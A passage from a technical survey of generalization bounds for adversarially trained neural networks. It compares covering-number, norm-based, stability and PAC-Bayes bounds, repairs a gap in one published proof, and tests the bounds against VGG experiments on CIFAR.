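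The width h appears in neither formula, but it can enter through the norms. The ratio bⱼ/sⱼ can range from 1 to h, so the bracket in the second bound lies between L^(3/2) and L^(3/2)·h.

The size factor of Theorem 7, M₁⋯M_L · √((Σ hⱼhⱼ₋₁) log(3L)), can exceed that of Golowich and colleagues, who use the same norms, by a factor of h√(log(3L)). Xiao, Fan and colleagues call their bound comparable to ordinary results because h√(L log L) is no larger than L^(3/2)·h. But the first of these factors multiplies a product of Frobenius norms, and the second multiplies a product of spectral norms. The ratio bⱼ/sⱼ reaches h only if the layer is a multiple of an orthogonal h × h matrix, whose Frobenius norm is √h times its spectral norm. Over L such layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is h^(L/2) times the product of the spectral norms.

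The extra factor comes from covering the whole ball of permitted weights, with one dimension per weight. That accounts for the √(dh) of Awasthi and colleagues and the √(Σ hⱼhⱼ₋₁) of Theorem 7. Mustafa and colleagues fill the d-dimensional set of perturbations instead. Xiao, Sun and colleagues estimate that this costs a factor of at least √(Ld), since the fineness of the grid depends on the product of the layers' norms. (If that product stays fixed as layers are added, only √d is left.)

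### Covering matrices with few entries

Bartlett and colleagues avoid the dimension count with a lemma of Bernard Maurey. Suppose the absolute values of the entries of a matrix W add up to a, and we draw k entries at random, each with probability proportional to its absolute value. Each draw gives a matrix whose only nonzero entry is in the drawn position and equals a or −a, with the sign of the original entry. W′ is the average of these k matrices.

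On average W′ equals W, and its root-mean-square distance from W in the Frobenius norm is at most a/√k. At least one outcome must therefore be that close. A matrix with hⱼ rows and hⱼ₋₁ columns allows at most (2hⱼhⱼ₋₁)^k outcomes, so the logarithm of the number of matrices needed for accuracy δ is about

(a²/δ²) · log(2hⱼhⱼ₋₁)

For a layer with 784 inputs and 100 units and δ = a/10, this bound is about 1,200. Covering the whole Frobenius ball of radius a to the same accuracy gives about 267,000.

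### The uniform covering number

Ordinary proofs cover the products WX for one fixed matrix X of features entering the layer. An attack can change these features, so Xiao, Sun and colleagues require a cover that works for every possible X. Let 𝒲 be the set of permitted weight matrices for a layer and 𝒳 the set of possible feature matrices. A finite set C is a ζ-uniform cover if, for every X in 𝒳 and W in 𝒲, some W′ in C puts W′X within ζ of WX. The uniform covering number is the size of the smallest such set.

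The proof then runs as follows:

1. For each layer, choose a uniform cover for all features that any permitted input and any permitted earlier layers can produce.
2. Given a network f, replace each matrix Wⱼ by a member W′ⱼ of that layer's cover, which gives a network f′.
3. For each training example, take the intermediate adversarial example x̄ᵢ, the single input at which f and f′ differ by at least as much as their adversarial losses do.
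4. Send these inputs through both networks. If Δⱼ is the distance between the two signals after layer j, then Δⱼ ≤ sⱼΔⱼ₋₁ + ζⱼ, where ζⱼ is the accuracy of that layer's cover.

Step 4 uses the same recursion as the ordinary proof. Adding up the errors bounds the covering number of the adversarial losses, and Dudley's integral turns that into a bound on ARC.

The printed argument has a gap. The definition allows a different W′ for each X, and the paper's proof that small uniform covers exist does choose W′ separately for each X. Step 4 needs a single W′ⱼ for every X, because x̄ᵢ depends on f′ and so exists only after f′ has been chosen. Maurey's lemma closes the gap if one applies it to W itself instead of to WX. Once ‖W − W′‖_F ≤ δ, the products WX and W′X differ by at most δ‖X‖_F for every X at once, and the number of matrices stays the same. (The matrices W′ must also obey the spectral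 limits. Replacing each one by a nearby permitted matrix ensures this and at most doubles the final bound.)

After this repair, the uniform cover covers the weight matrices, as in Theorem 7. Xiao, Sun and colleagues write that Maurey's lemma cannot bound such a cover. This is true for a Frobenius ball but not for matrices with a limited entrywise sum. The improvement comes from limiting the entrywise sum instead of the Frobenius norm.

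### The theorem, and what it matches

Let aⱼ limit the sum of the absolute values of the entries of layer j, and let B̃ be the greatest 2-norm of any input the attacker can produce from the training set. The activations are 1-Lipschitz and map zero to zero. For the ramp loss with margin γ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class has a robust gap of at most

Õ( (B̃/(γ√n)) · s₁⋯s_L · (Σ (aⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3))^(3/2) + √(log(1/δ)/n) )

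where Õ hides constants and logarithms, including log(dh). The bound concerns the adversarial loss itself and holds for any depth, any number of classes and any set of perturbations. (The covering bound printed just before it lacks a factor n and some squares, but the theorem has the form that the corrected calculation gives.)

Without an attacker, B̃ becomes B and the bound matches the one in the first version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper. Their second version replaces aⱼ with the smaller bⱼ. The second version's cover rescales each feature by its size on the sample, and an attacker can change that size. aⱼ can be as large as √h·bⱼ, although Xiao, Sun and colleagues call the difference minor because they consider the two norms close.

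The next table shows how much this matters. It gives the size factors for four 256 × 256 layers of spectral norm 1, without constants or logarithms of n and h. Each column uses one kind of matrix for all the layers. (Golowich and colleagues prove their bound for a single output, so their row is only a comparison of formulas.)

| Bound | One nonzero entry | Permutation matrix | Orthogonal, entries ±1/16 |
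|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, ordinary | 2 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Bartlett and colleagues, second version, ordinary | 8 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Xiao, Sun and colleagues, robust | 8 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| Theorem 7, robust | 807 | 53 million | 53 million |
| Theorem 7 with spectral norms, robust | 807 | 807 | 807 |

The proof of Theorem 7 also works with spectral norms in place of Frobenius norms, and *Bridging the Gap* quotes the result in that form. For orthogonal layers, this simple count of the weights gives a smaller value than all the other formulas, including the ordinary ones. The newer robust bound is better when a few large weights dominate each layer, here when aⱼ/sⱼ is below about 100, but dense random matrices of this size have ratios above 1,000. So the logarithmic dependence on width holds only if the norms stay fixed as the network widens.

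The theorem shows that two upper bounds have nearly the same form, which is weaker than the published abstract's conclusion that "the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical". The repaired cover keeps f and f′ close at every input of length up to B̃, so the same bound applies to an attacker who may replace an image with any other of length up to B̃. Against such an attacker, a network's adversarial loss depends only on the label, so with K classes the ARC is at most √(K/n), whatever the weights. The theorem's bound is the same for this attacker as for one who can barely change the image, although the true complexities can be very different.

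Ordinary bounds have also improved since 2017. For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds that depend on the initial weights and grow only logarithmically with width. Matching lower bounds show that these bounds are tight up to a constant, and in experiments they stay below 1 even for heavily overparameterized networks. For deep networks, *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) reports an explicit depth dependence of at most √L or L in almost all cases, where a constant of the function class determines which applies. The robust theorem has a factor of L^(3/2) when the ratios aⱼ/sⱼ are constant.

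### Where the √d went

If all training inputs have length B, the lower bound in Theorem 6 of Yin and colleagues is a constant times r(B + ε√d)/√n for an ℓ∞ attack, where r limits the product of the spectral norms. This does not conflict with a bound that depends on d only logarithmically, because B̃ contains the √d. For an attack of radius ε in the p-norm,

B̃ ≤ B + max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · ε

which is B + ε√d when p = ∞. The upper and lower bounds therefore share the factor s₁⋯s_L(B + ε√d)/√n, and they differ by the bracket of norm ratios and by logarithms.

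Xiao, Sun and colleagues call the effect of d minimal and say that rescaling the norms can mitigate it. The effect is small for ordinary photographs because B also grows like √d, as it did for linear classifiers. With ε = 8/255 and a typical brightness of 0.5, the attack adds about 6% to B. But rescaling only moves the √d to another place in the formula.

For an ℓ∞ attack, B in Theorem 7 is the largest pixel value, and the factor max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)) = √d multiplies B + ε. The term √d·B would remain without an attack (ε = 0), because √d converts a bound on pixel values into a bound on the Euclidean norm of the image.

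In Theorem 8 of Xiao, Fan and colleagues, the factor disappears. Here Mⱼ limits the largest 1-norm of any row of layer j, which the paper calls the (1,∞)-norm. For a 1-Lipschitz loss and activation,

Rad(H̃) ≤ (24/√n) · (B + ε) · M₁⋯M_L · √((Σ hⱼhⱼ₋₁) log(3L))

A matrix with such rows multiplies a signal's largest coordinate, in absolute value, by at most Mⱼ. The proof can therefore track this value through the network instead of the signal's Euclidean length, and an ℓ∞ attack changes it by at most ε, regardless of the input dimension.

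But the bound still depends on d in two ways. Since h₀ = d, the first layer contributes h₁d to the sum under the root, so the bound grows at least like √d. The row norms can contribute another factor of √d if the weights are spread evenly over the inputs, as with linear classifiers. On the VGG networks that Xiao, Fan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the product of the row norms was several orders of magnitude larger than the product of the Frobenius norms, a much bigger gap than √d, which is about 55.

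For linear predictors, *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) again finds an attacker's term that depends on the dual norm, so bounding the 1-norm of the weights controls it under an ℓ∞ attack. It is unclear whether a similar constraint could remove the √d for deep networks. If the absolute values of the first layer's entries sum to at most a₁, an ℓ∞ attack changes the layer's output by at most εa₁ in Euclidean norm. The attacker's part of the theorem in *Bridging the Gap* is at least ε√d · a₁s₂⋯s_L/√n, so it may be too large by a factor of √d for such a class. Theorem 6 doesn't settle this, because it constrains only the spectral norms. Khim and Loh's bound has no explicit d once the first layer's row norms are fixed, but it applies to the tree transform instead of the adversarial loss.

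### What the lower bounds prove

Theorem 9 of Xiao, Fan and colleagues states that, for some activation and some training set, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least

c · (B + ε) · M₁⋯M_L/√n

for a constant c > 0. The proof uses the identity activation and lets only one unit per layer do any work, so the network reduces to a linear classifier. It actually gives a stronger result for Frobenius norms, because it keeps the factor √d under an ℓ∞ attack, which the theorem as stated omits. For row norms there is no such factor.

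The lower bound also has the same dependence on ε and d with ReLU activations if half the labels are −1. A chain of single ReLU units computes a multiple of ρ(w·x), so the lower bound for one ReLU unit in the previous section applies.

So the √d that multiplies B + ε in Theorem 7 is necessary if the attack is ℓ∞, the weights have limited Frobenius norms, and B measures the brightest pixel. Up to constants, the gap between the two bounds is √((Σ hⱼhⱼ₋₁) log(3L)), which Xiao, Fan and colleagues describe as a gap in depth and width. No lower bound discussed here grows with h or L.

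With no attacker, this extra factor is an artefact of the proof, since the bound of Golowich and colleagues has no width and only √L. The same is true for very weak attacks, by a short argument. An ℓ2 attack cannot lower any margin by more than εM₁⋯M_L. Lowering a margin increases the correlation with the random signs only where the sign is negative, which is half the time on average. Hence

Rad(F̃) ≤ Rad(F) + εM₁⋯M_L/2

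If ε is at most B/√n, the second term is no larger than the usual ordinary bound, and the total does not depend on width. For larger ε, this bound stops shrinking as n grows, but it can still be smaller than Theorem 7's in practice. For the network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units from the previous section, with n = 60,000 and ε = B/10, the short argument gives 0.061·BM₁M₂, while Theorem 7 gives about 40·BM₁M₂. Theorem 7's bound becomes the smaller one only at about 39 billion examples. It remains open whether the complexity must grow with width when ε is fixed and n becomes large.

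Counting the weights more exactly doesn't close the gap. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses the fact that different weights can give the same function, for example when two hidden units swap places. Its covers bound the difference between two networks at every input, so they apply directly to adversarial losses. Using the symmetries removes one dimension per hidden unit and subtracts a factorial term from the logarithm of the covering number. For the network with 100 hidden units, this removes 100 of 78,500 dimensions and subtracts log(100!), about 364, from a logarithm of more than 140,000.

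Another lower bound comes from noisy labels. *Does Order Matter* (2026) considers regression with squared error and a predictor whose output changes by at most K times the change in its input. If the label noise has variance v and the predictor's error on the unperturbed training data is only v − τ, its robust training error is at most (√(v − τ) + Kε)², while its expected error on new data is at least v. The robust gap is therefore positive whenever Kε < √v − √(v − τ), and by the uniform bound, the class of robust losses must be complex enough to account for that gap. The guaranteed gap shrinks as ε grows, so the complexity it implies comes from fitting noise, not from the attack.

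*Concave Certificates* (2026) questions whether attacks add complexity. For linear models, its bound on the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity grows with ε. Under a second measure of complexity, the attacked class is never more complex than the ordinary one, and the paper explains that perturbations "merely shift the entire loss class". This agrees with the grid of shifts for linear classifiers, where √d appeared in the ARC but almost disappeared from the guarantee. The √d in Theorems 6 and 9 comes from linear classifiers inside the network class, so these theorems prove that the ARC must contain √d, but not that the robust gap of a trained network must.

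### The network bounds side by side

The last column treats the norms as fixed. It leaves out constants and, except for log d and log h, most logarithms.

| Bound | Loss | Hidden layers | Activation | Attack | Norms of weights; inputs | Growth with n, d, h and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, Theorem 8 | SDP surrogate | One | ReLU | ℓ∞ | Spectral, entrywise 1-norm of W₁, row 2-norms of W₂; 2-norm | 1/√n, log d, log h |
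| Khim and Loh | Tree transform | Any | Non-decreasing, 1-Lipschitz, zero at zero | Any p-norm | Absolute row sums, Frobenius and row q-norms of W₁; 2-norm | 1/√n, √L |
| Gao and Wang | FGSM loss | Any | Smooth | FGSM | Spectral norms and ranks | No L for low-rank layers with normalised spectral norms |
| Kouni | One-step loss | Unfolding network | Soft-thresholding | One ℓ2 gradient step | Spectral norm of the shared N × d matrix; output length | √(NdL/n) |
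| Awasthi and colleagues, explicit | Adversarial | One | 1-Lipschitz, zero at zero | Any r-norm | p-norm per unit, 1-norm of output weights; r-norm | √(dh log n/n), times Δ |
| Awasthi and colleagues, data-dependent | Adversarial | One | ReLU | r-norm, 1 < r < ∞ | As above; p*-norm | C√Π/√n, times Δ; C and Π can grow with n and h |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Adversarial | Any | Lipschitz | Any that a finite grid approximates | Spectral and row 2-norms; 2-norm | 1/√n, √d, log h, up to L² |
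| Xiao, Fan and colleagues, Theorem 7 | Adversarial | Any | Lipschitz, zero at zero | Any p-norm | Frobenius; p-norm | √(Σ hⱼhⱼ₋₁ log(3L)/n), times √d for ℓ∞ |
| Xiao, Fan and colleagues, Theorem 8 | Adversarial | Any | Lipschitz, zero at zero | Any p-norm | Largest row 1-norm; p-norm | √(Σ hⱼhⱼ₋₁ log(3L)/n) |
| Xiao, Sun and colleagues | Adversarial | Any | Lipschitz, zero at zero | Any | Spectral and entrywise 1-norms; 2-norm | 1/√n, log(dh), L^(3/2); ε√d for ℓ∞ |
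| Lower bound: Yin and colleagues, Theorem 6 | Worst-case margin | Any | ReLU | ℓ∞ | Product of spectral norms; 2-norm | 1/√n, ε√d |
| Lower bound: Xiao, Fan and colleagues, Theorem 9 | Worst-case margin | Any | Identity | Any p-norm | Frobenius or largest row 1-norm; p-norm | 1/√n; √d for Frobenius norms and ℓ∞ |

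## Do the bounds explain how trained networks behave?

The upper bounds for deep networks are products of two factors. The first depends on the data and the architecture, and the second is the product of the layers' norms divided by the margin. Xiao and colleagues measured the second factor in trained networks to see whether it could explain the networks' poor robust generalization.

### The VGG experiments

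The experiments covered 88 trained image classifiers from the VGG family, from VGG-11 to VGG-19 (the number counts the weight layers). The data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and the training sets held between 10,000 and 50,000 images. Each run made 200 passes through the data, and the learning rate was cut tenfold after passes 100 and 150. The attack was ℓ∞ PGD with ε = 8/255, using 20 steps in training and 40 in testing.

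For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Training method and test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Standard, attacked images | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial, clean images | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial, attacked images | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

The gap in the second row is 0% because the standard network's accuracy under attack is 0% on both training and new images. The margin bounds are uninformative in this case, since no training image keeps a positive margin under attack and so the training term alone is 1.

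The last two rows describe the same network, so we can split its robust gap into two parts. An image that the network gets wrong without an attack also counts as an error under attack. These ordinary mistakes make up 26.34 points of the 58.92% robust test error. The other 32.58 points are images that the network classifies correctly until an attack perturbs them. Only 0.02% of training images are in this second group. The network has learned to keep its answer constant when nearly any training image is perturbed, but this doesn't carry over to about a third of new images.

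Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) use a similar split in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They show that the robust error is at most the probability that an attack changes the network's answer on a new input, plus an ordinary Rademacher bound on the clean error. The first term does not depend on labels, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. But the theorem does not bound that term, which accounts for more than half of VGG-19's robust gap.

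### The explanation from weight norms

Xiao and colleagues compare their own bound with the ordinary bound of Golowich and colleagues. Leaving out constants, they write the factors that do not depend on training as

C_std = B√L/√n and C_adv = (B + ε)h√(L log L)/√n

and the factor that does as W = ‖W₁‖_F⋯‖W_L‖_F/γ. For γ they take the 5th percentile of the margins on the training set, measured on PGD examples if the network was adversarially trained. W_std and W_adv are the values of W after the two kinds of training.

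For every VGG network on both datasets, the product of norms was larger after adversarial training. The margins were also smaller, which contributed modestly. The three informative gaps then fall in the same order as the three bounds:

| Gap | Size | Matching bound |
|---|---|---|
| Robust gap after adversarial training | 58.90% | C_adv · W_adv |
| Ordinary gap after adversarial training | 26.34% | C_std · W_adv |
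| Ordinary gap after standard training | 10.45% | C_std · W_std |

From this they infer two causes of poor robust generalization. The difference between C_std and C_adv is inherent in the min-max problem and so unavoidable. The difference between W_std and W_adv comes from larger weights, which better training methods might reduce. They hypothesize that the weights grow because networks with small norms cannot fit the attacked training images.

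Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, changes the norms directly. The usual setting reduced both the product of norms and the robust gap compared with no weight decay. As the decay for VGG-16 was raised from 0.001 to 0.009, the robust gap was smallest between 0.003 and 0.007, while the training error rose. From 0.006 upwards, more than 5% of the training images had negative margins under attack. At 0.009, the network had an error of 90% on both training and test images, the same as guessing among ten classes. The smallest product of norms found was 6.01 × 10¹², at a decay of 0.004, still more than three times the 1.90 × 10¹² of standard training.

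However, a smaller gap did not mean a more robust network. Xiao and colleagues report that a weight decay of 0.0005 gave the best robust accuracy, while the values that minimised the gap were 6 to 14 times larger. At least some of the reduction in the gap came from higher training error.

### Are the gaps proportional to the bounds?

The argument assumes that each gap is proportional to its bound. The theorems prove only that a gap is no larger than its bound, so the proportionality is an empirical claim, which we can test with the paper's own numbers.

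The first two rows of the table above concern one network with one set of weights, so the ratio of the gaps should equal C_adv/C_std, which is (1 + ε/B) · h√(log L). The width h is at least the number of inputs, 3,072, so the predicted ratio is more than 5,000 for 19 layers. The measured ratio is 2.2. Nearly all of the predicted increase comes from the factor h√(log L), an artefact of covering the weights one dimension at a time in the proof, and the bound in *Bridging the Gap* avoids much of it. Without this factor, the predicted increase would be far too small, because 1 + ε/B, the part that involves the attack radius, is only about 1.06 for images of typical brightness.

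The robust gap is also not proportional to the product of norms across architectures. In the CIFAR-10 plots, the product is around 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ for VGG-11 and 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for VGG-19. Proportionality would put VGG-11's robust gap below one percentage point, but its plotted gaps range from roughly 20 to 70 points. Xiao and colleagues caution that larger networks naturally have larger norms and that only comparisons within an architecture are meaningful.

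Even within one architecture, the norm product is only weakly related to the robust generalization gap. Across adversarially trained VGG-19 networks with different sample sizes, with and without weight decay, the norm products vary by about five orders of magnitude, while the robust gaps stay between roughly 58 and 68 points. At most, these results show that a larger product goes with a larger gap.

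That association may not be causal either. Changing the weight decay is an intervention, but it affects both the size of the weights and how well the network fits the training data. If the authors' hypothesis is right, the weights grow because the training set is hard to fit robustly. That difficulty could widen the generalization gap in another way, for example by making the network memorise individual images, and the larger norms would then accompany the gap without causing it.

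The bounds are useless as guarantees for these networks. Xiao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the values exceed 10⁹. Since the bounds shrink like 1/√n, bringing 10⁹ down to 1 would take about 5 × 10²² training images, even if the norms and margins stayed the same. The small network with 100 hidden units considered earlier needed only hundreds of millions of images, because its bound multiplies the norms of two layers instead of nineteen.

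### The objection to uniform bounds

Loose constants may not be the only problem. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that convolutional networks can fit CIFAR-10 images with random labels, although the same networks generalize well when trained on the true labels. The uniform bound for a class that can fit any labels is vacuous, even when the labels are the true ones. (Their networks faced no attacks. To make the ARC equally large, networks would have to fit random labels over the whole ball around each image.)

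Researchers usually respond by restricting the class by its norms and margins. If random labels require larger weights or smaller margins than true labels, a bound that includes these quantities can differ between the two cases. Yin and colleagues note that Rademacher and PAC-Bayes bounds tend to match experiments when properly normalised by the margin.

In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that no such restriction may be enough. They constructed problems in which the uniform bound is vacuous even when the class contains only the classifiers that the training algorithm returns on typical samples. A simplified version of their construction is easy to check.

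Suppose each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.07 times the label, and 10,000 coordinates of Gaussian noise whose total length is about 1. The learner adds up the vectors yᵢxᵢ over n = 100 training examples, which amounts to one step of gradient descent from zero. On a new example, the signal contributes about 0.5 to the margin and the noise adds a random amount of typical size 0.1, so the classifier errs on fewer than one in a million new examples.

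Reversing the noise in every training example while keeping the signal gives a sample exactly as likely as the original. Training added each original example's noise to the weights, which raised that example's margin by about 1. The reversed noise instead lowers the margin by about 1, so the margin becomes about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

So for almost any sample, the class contains a classifier (the one trained on the reversed sample) that misclassifies every point in the original sample but has almost no true risk. The symmetrisation proof uses the same complexity term to bound the difference between training error and true risk in both directions, so 2 Rad(H) must be about 1.

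Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) write in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* that the earlier robust bounds inherit this limitation. In the example, however, the uniform bound is nearly exact for robust error, though it was very loose for ordinary error. The learned weight vector has length about 12.2, so an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.06 lowers every margin by about 0.73. Training examples start with margins near 1.5 and are still classified correctly. New examples start near 0.5, and about 99% of them are misclassified, so the robust gap is close to 1. A classifier that used only the signal would have withstood this attack, so the failure comes from fitting the noise.

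The same contrast appears in a standard model that Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues introduced in 2018 and that Zhai and colleagues also analyse. The two classes are Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, with means ±θ of length about √d and noise proportional to d^(1/4) in each coordinate. One labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, no learner succeeds with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d labelled examples. With n examples, the Rademacher bound for linear classifiers has a complexity term of order d^(1/4)/√n, since the inputs have length of order d^(3/4) and the best margins are of order √d. The bound therefore requires about √d examples. For a fixed ε, this is close to the number needed for robust learning but far more than the one example needed for ordinary learning.

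Neither example is a deep network, but they suggest that Nagarajan and Kolter's objection is weaker when the network fails on new data. A vacuous bound is still a poor explanation, because it would be equally vacuous for a network that had learned the signal.

### Bounds that favour simple functions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts that Rademacher complexity says little about classes that can fit noise, but disputes that deep learning requires a new theory. On this view the size of the class doesn't matter if training prefers simple functions. The relevant guarantee assigns every function h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

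R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n )

for losses between 0 and 1. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each function with failure probability δP(h) and adds up the failures. If P favours functions with short descriptions, log(1/P(h)) is roughly the size of the compressed network in bits, times log 2. Wilson cites a 2022 result of this kind by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, which guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

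The theorem holds for any bounded loss, including the error under a fixed PGD attack, though Wilson doesn't discuss attacks. With 50,000 images, the complexity term is below 1 only if the network compresses to less than about 18 kilobytes, whereas a network with 20 million weights takes up 80 megabytes at the usual 32 bits per weight.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the complexity term. The adversarially trained VGG-19 has a robust gap of 0.589, so unless the training sample was an unlucky one, the complexity term must be at least that large, and no method can compress the network to less than about 6 kilobytes. More generally, any valid upper bound on this network's error under attack must be at least 58.9%, and only a network that has not overfitted can have a small bound.

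### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting late in training may have caused much of the 58.90% gap. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found in 2020 that robust test error usually begins to rise soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and that stopping training early avoids most of this rise.

This pattern is hard for a bound to explain. The sample size, depth, width, input norm and attack radius stay fixed during a run, so C_adv can't explain why the robust test error starts to rise. Only the norms and the margins vary. Since the robust test error is the training error plus the gap, it rises only when the gap grows faster than the training error falls. An explanation based on norms would have to show that W grows fast enough to cause this at the right time. It would also have to explain why the effect is mild at ε = 2/255 and nearly absent in ordinary training, where long runs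 usually do little harm to test accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues plot norms against sample size and weight decay but not against training time, so their experiments do not show whether the norms increase when the robust test error does. A useful follow-up would record both after each epoch, at several attack radii.

### Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability bounds depend on the training procedure instead of the function class, specifically on how much the trained network changes when we replace one training example. If the replacement never changes the loss on any input by more than β, the expected generalization gap is at most β.

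When the loss is smooth and convex, a gradient descent step on the same example does not move two runs further apart if the step is small enough. The adversarial loss is not smooth. For a linear classifier with a single weight w, the hinge loss under attack contains the term ε|w|, whose slope jumps from −ε to ε at zero. Suppose ε = 0.1, the step size is 0.1, and two runs have w = 0.001 and w = −0.001. On the same example, this term moves the first weight down by 0.01 and the second up by 0.01. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018, regardless of the size of the training set.

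Yue Xing and colleagues studied the stability of adversarial training in 2021, as did Jiancong Xiao and colleagues in 2022 and 2024. According to Xiao and colleagues, these studies suggest that the non-smooth loss may be a cause of poor generalization. The 2022 bound has a term that grows with ε and the number of training steps but doesn't shrink as n grows. This fits robust overfitting better than a norm bound does, since it predicts that longer training and stronger attacks are harmful and that early stopping helps. But because it is an upper bound, its growth doesn't prove that the generalization gap grows.

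### VC-type results

The VC dimension does not depend on norms or margins. Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved in 2019 that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but that for some classes the learner must return a classifier from outside the class. Adversarial training always picks a classifier from within the class, so a small VC dimension does not guarantee that it will succeed.

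The result concerns what is possible in the worst case and gives no number for a particular network. Xiao and colleagues object that Montasser and colleagues don't show how to compute their bounds for neural networks, and neither do Cullina and colleagues, who defined an adversarial VC dimension. Idan Attias and colleagues give a computable bound, but only for an attacker who chooses from a finite list of k perturbations for each image, and the bound grows with k.

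### PAC-Bayes and the first non-vacuous robust bounds

PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees for a network with random weights. One fixes a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution Q. The complexity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is small if Q stays close to P. To extend this guarantee to an ordinary network with fixed weights, the proof shows that small random changes to the weights hardly affect the margins.

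Farzan Farnia, Jesse Zhang and David Tse used this method in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018). Their bounds cover three gradient-based attack schemes, including FGSM-type steps and PGD, and not every perturbation in the ball. In 2023 Jiancong Xiao, Ruoyu Sun and Zhi-Quan Luo gave a PAC-Bayes bound for the adversarial loss itself. *S2O* (2026), a paper on a training method that uses the statistics of the weights, calls it tighter than a previous bound because it lacks an extra term for the attack. For a ReLU network with spectral norms sⱼ, its complexity term is of order

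√( ((B + ε)² L² h log(Lh) · Φ + log(nL/δ)) / (γ²n) ), where Φ = s₁²⋯s_L² · Σ ‖Wⱼ‖_F²/sⱼ²

For four orthogonal 256 × 256 layers, this bound has a size factor of 2,048, leaving out the logarithm. This equals the factor in the ordinary bound of Bartlett and colleagues and is a sixteenth of the factor in *Bridging the Gap*. For layers with one nonzero entry, the factor is 128, compared with 8 in *Bridging the Gap*. The bound still contains the product of spectral norms, and Mustafa and colleagues describe it, too, as vacuous for modern networks.

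They avoid the product by keeping the weights random. Their version of the theorem bounds the robust risk r of the random network through

kl(r̂, r) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / n

where r̂ is a robust training loss and kl compares two coins with those probabilities of heads. For instance, if r̂ = 0.30 and the right-hand side is 0.05, the risk is at most about 0.455. With 50,000 images, that allows a divergence of nearly 2,500.

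However, Mustafa and colleagues prove that adding noise to the weights raises the expected loss under attack, even for a linear classifier. In *Computing non-vacuous PAC-Bayes generalization bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, they note that a higher training loss under attack often makes PAC-Bayes bounds vacuous. To address this, they use randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and at least 84% of the noisy copies receive the same answer, no ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 can change that answer. The training loss r̂ counts every image that is misclassified or falls short of the required percentage. It can be estimated by sampling, without searching for the worst-case perturbation.

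Mustafa and colleagues report the first non-vacuous robust risk bounds for neural networks, using convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These networks have random weights and smoothed inputs, and the attack is in the ℓ2 norm, so the result doesn't cover a VGG-19 trained with ℓ∞ PGD. Because r̂ is a surrogate that upper-bounds the adversarial loss, the result also certifies risk more directly than it explains the generalization gap.

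*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the ordinary error of trained networks without modifying them. Norm-based bounds have changed little. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues still described tighter bounds for realistic networks as an open problem, both with and without an attacker.
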